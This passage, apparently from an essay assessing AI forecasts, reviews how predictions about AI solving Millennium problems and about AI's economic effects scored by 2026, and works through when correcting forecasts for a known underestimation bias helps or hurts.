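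Someone still has to confirm that the statement at the top of the code matches the real hypothesis. Nobody outside the team had reported doing so a few days later, when Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) described the proof. James Maynard of Oxford was 98% or 99% sure the proof was correct.

Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. If the proof stands, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.81. They made it after the Navier–Stokes announcement, so they would have underestimated progress even after seeing one surprise.

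Forecasts that counted AI assistance did somewhat better. Between August and September 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Events in 2026 don't refute that forecast, since it covered any solution by 2040, but they suggest the probability was too low. Todd's own forecast was 7% by the end of 2027.

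These successes may still come from problems that happen to suit AI. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, OpenAI published 372 groups of results in October after trying about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on perhaps one in ten. Its later result on another Millennium problem, in the physics of subatomic particles, settled only half of the problem. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, guesses in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that the other half is "pretty far off", a forecast nobody can score yet.

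### Where forecasts of slow change held

Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and he finds none. AI companies' revenue and the use of AI at work both exceeded the median forecasts, but they are still small relative to the whole economy.

Forecasts of little change often score well. Suppose one forecaster gave a 2% chance that AI would visibly raise economic growth by the end of 2026, and another gave 20%. If it doesn't, their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.0004 and 0.04, both excellent. If AI does raise growth in a later year, a forecaster who still gave 2% for that year will score 0.96. The forecasts that held up until 2026 are good evidence about how slowly companies adopt AI, but weak evidence about how much AI will eventually change the economy.

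### Correcting for a known bias

Any correction for people's tendency to underestimate benchmarks would have to differ by source and subject, because superforecasters were too low on benchmarks, company leaders were too high, and most people were about right on GDP. Some people have also already corrected themselves. Todd says he had fixed both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since, so raising his newer ones would probably make them too high.

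Most of the evidence for the bias also comes from a few independent causes. Reasoning models raised scores in mathematics, coding and other subjects at the same time, so a forecaster who didn't foresee them would have been too low on all of these benchmarks. Ten misses with that shared cause are closer to one piece of evidence for the bias than to ten.

Suppose a forecaster expects the ECI to rise by 10 points next year, and earlier forecasts of this kind were 5 points too low. Raising the forecast to 15 removes the error if the trend continues. If progress stops, the corrected forecast is off by 15 points instead of 10. With p as the chance of a stop, the expected squared errors are

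corrected: 225p
uncorrected: 25(1 − p) + 100p

They are equal when p is one in six, and the correction helps only if a stop is less likely than that. Under Gott's rule, a seven-year-old trend has a 12.5% chance of ending within a year, so the correction helps. If the trend is only two years old, the chance is 33%, and the correction does more harm than good.

The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 15(1 − p), which is 10 points when p is one third. The forecaster in the example may therefore have been unbiased and allowed for a stop that didn't come. Such a forecast looks too low every year until the trend ends, when it looks too high. But if the chance of a stop were one third each year, the trend would continue for five years only 13% of the time. Each further underestimate is therefore a reason to lower the estimated chance of a stop.

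The case for correcting forecasts upward seems strongest after a long run of underestimates, even when the trend is about to turn. Forecasters can limit the damage by separately estimating the expected gain if the trend continues and the chance that it breaks, so that people can score each estimate. A single number halfway between the old trend and the new one, like some of Todd's early forecasts, makes it unclear which estimate was wrong.
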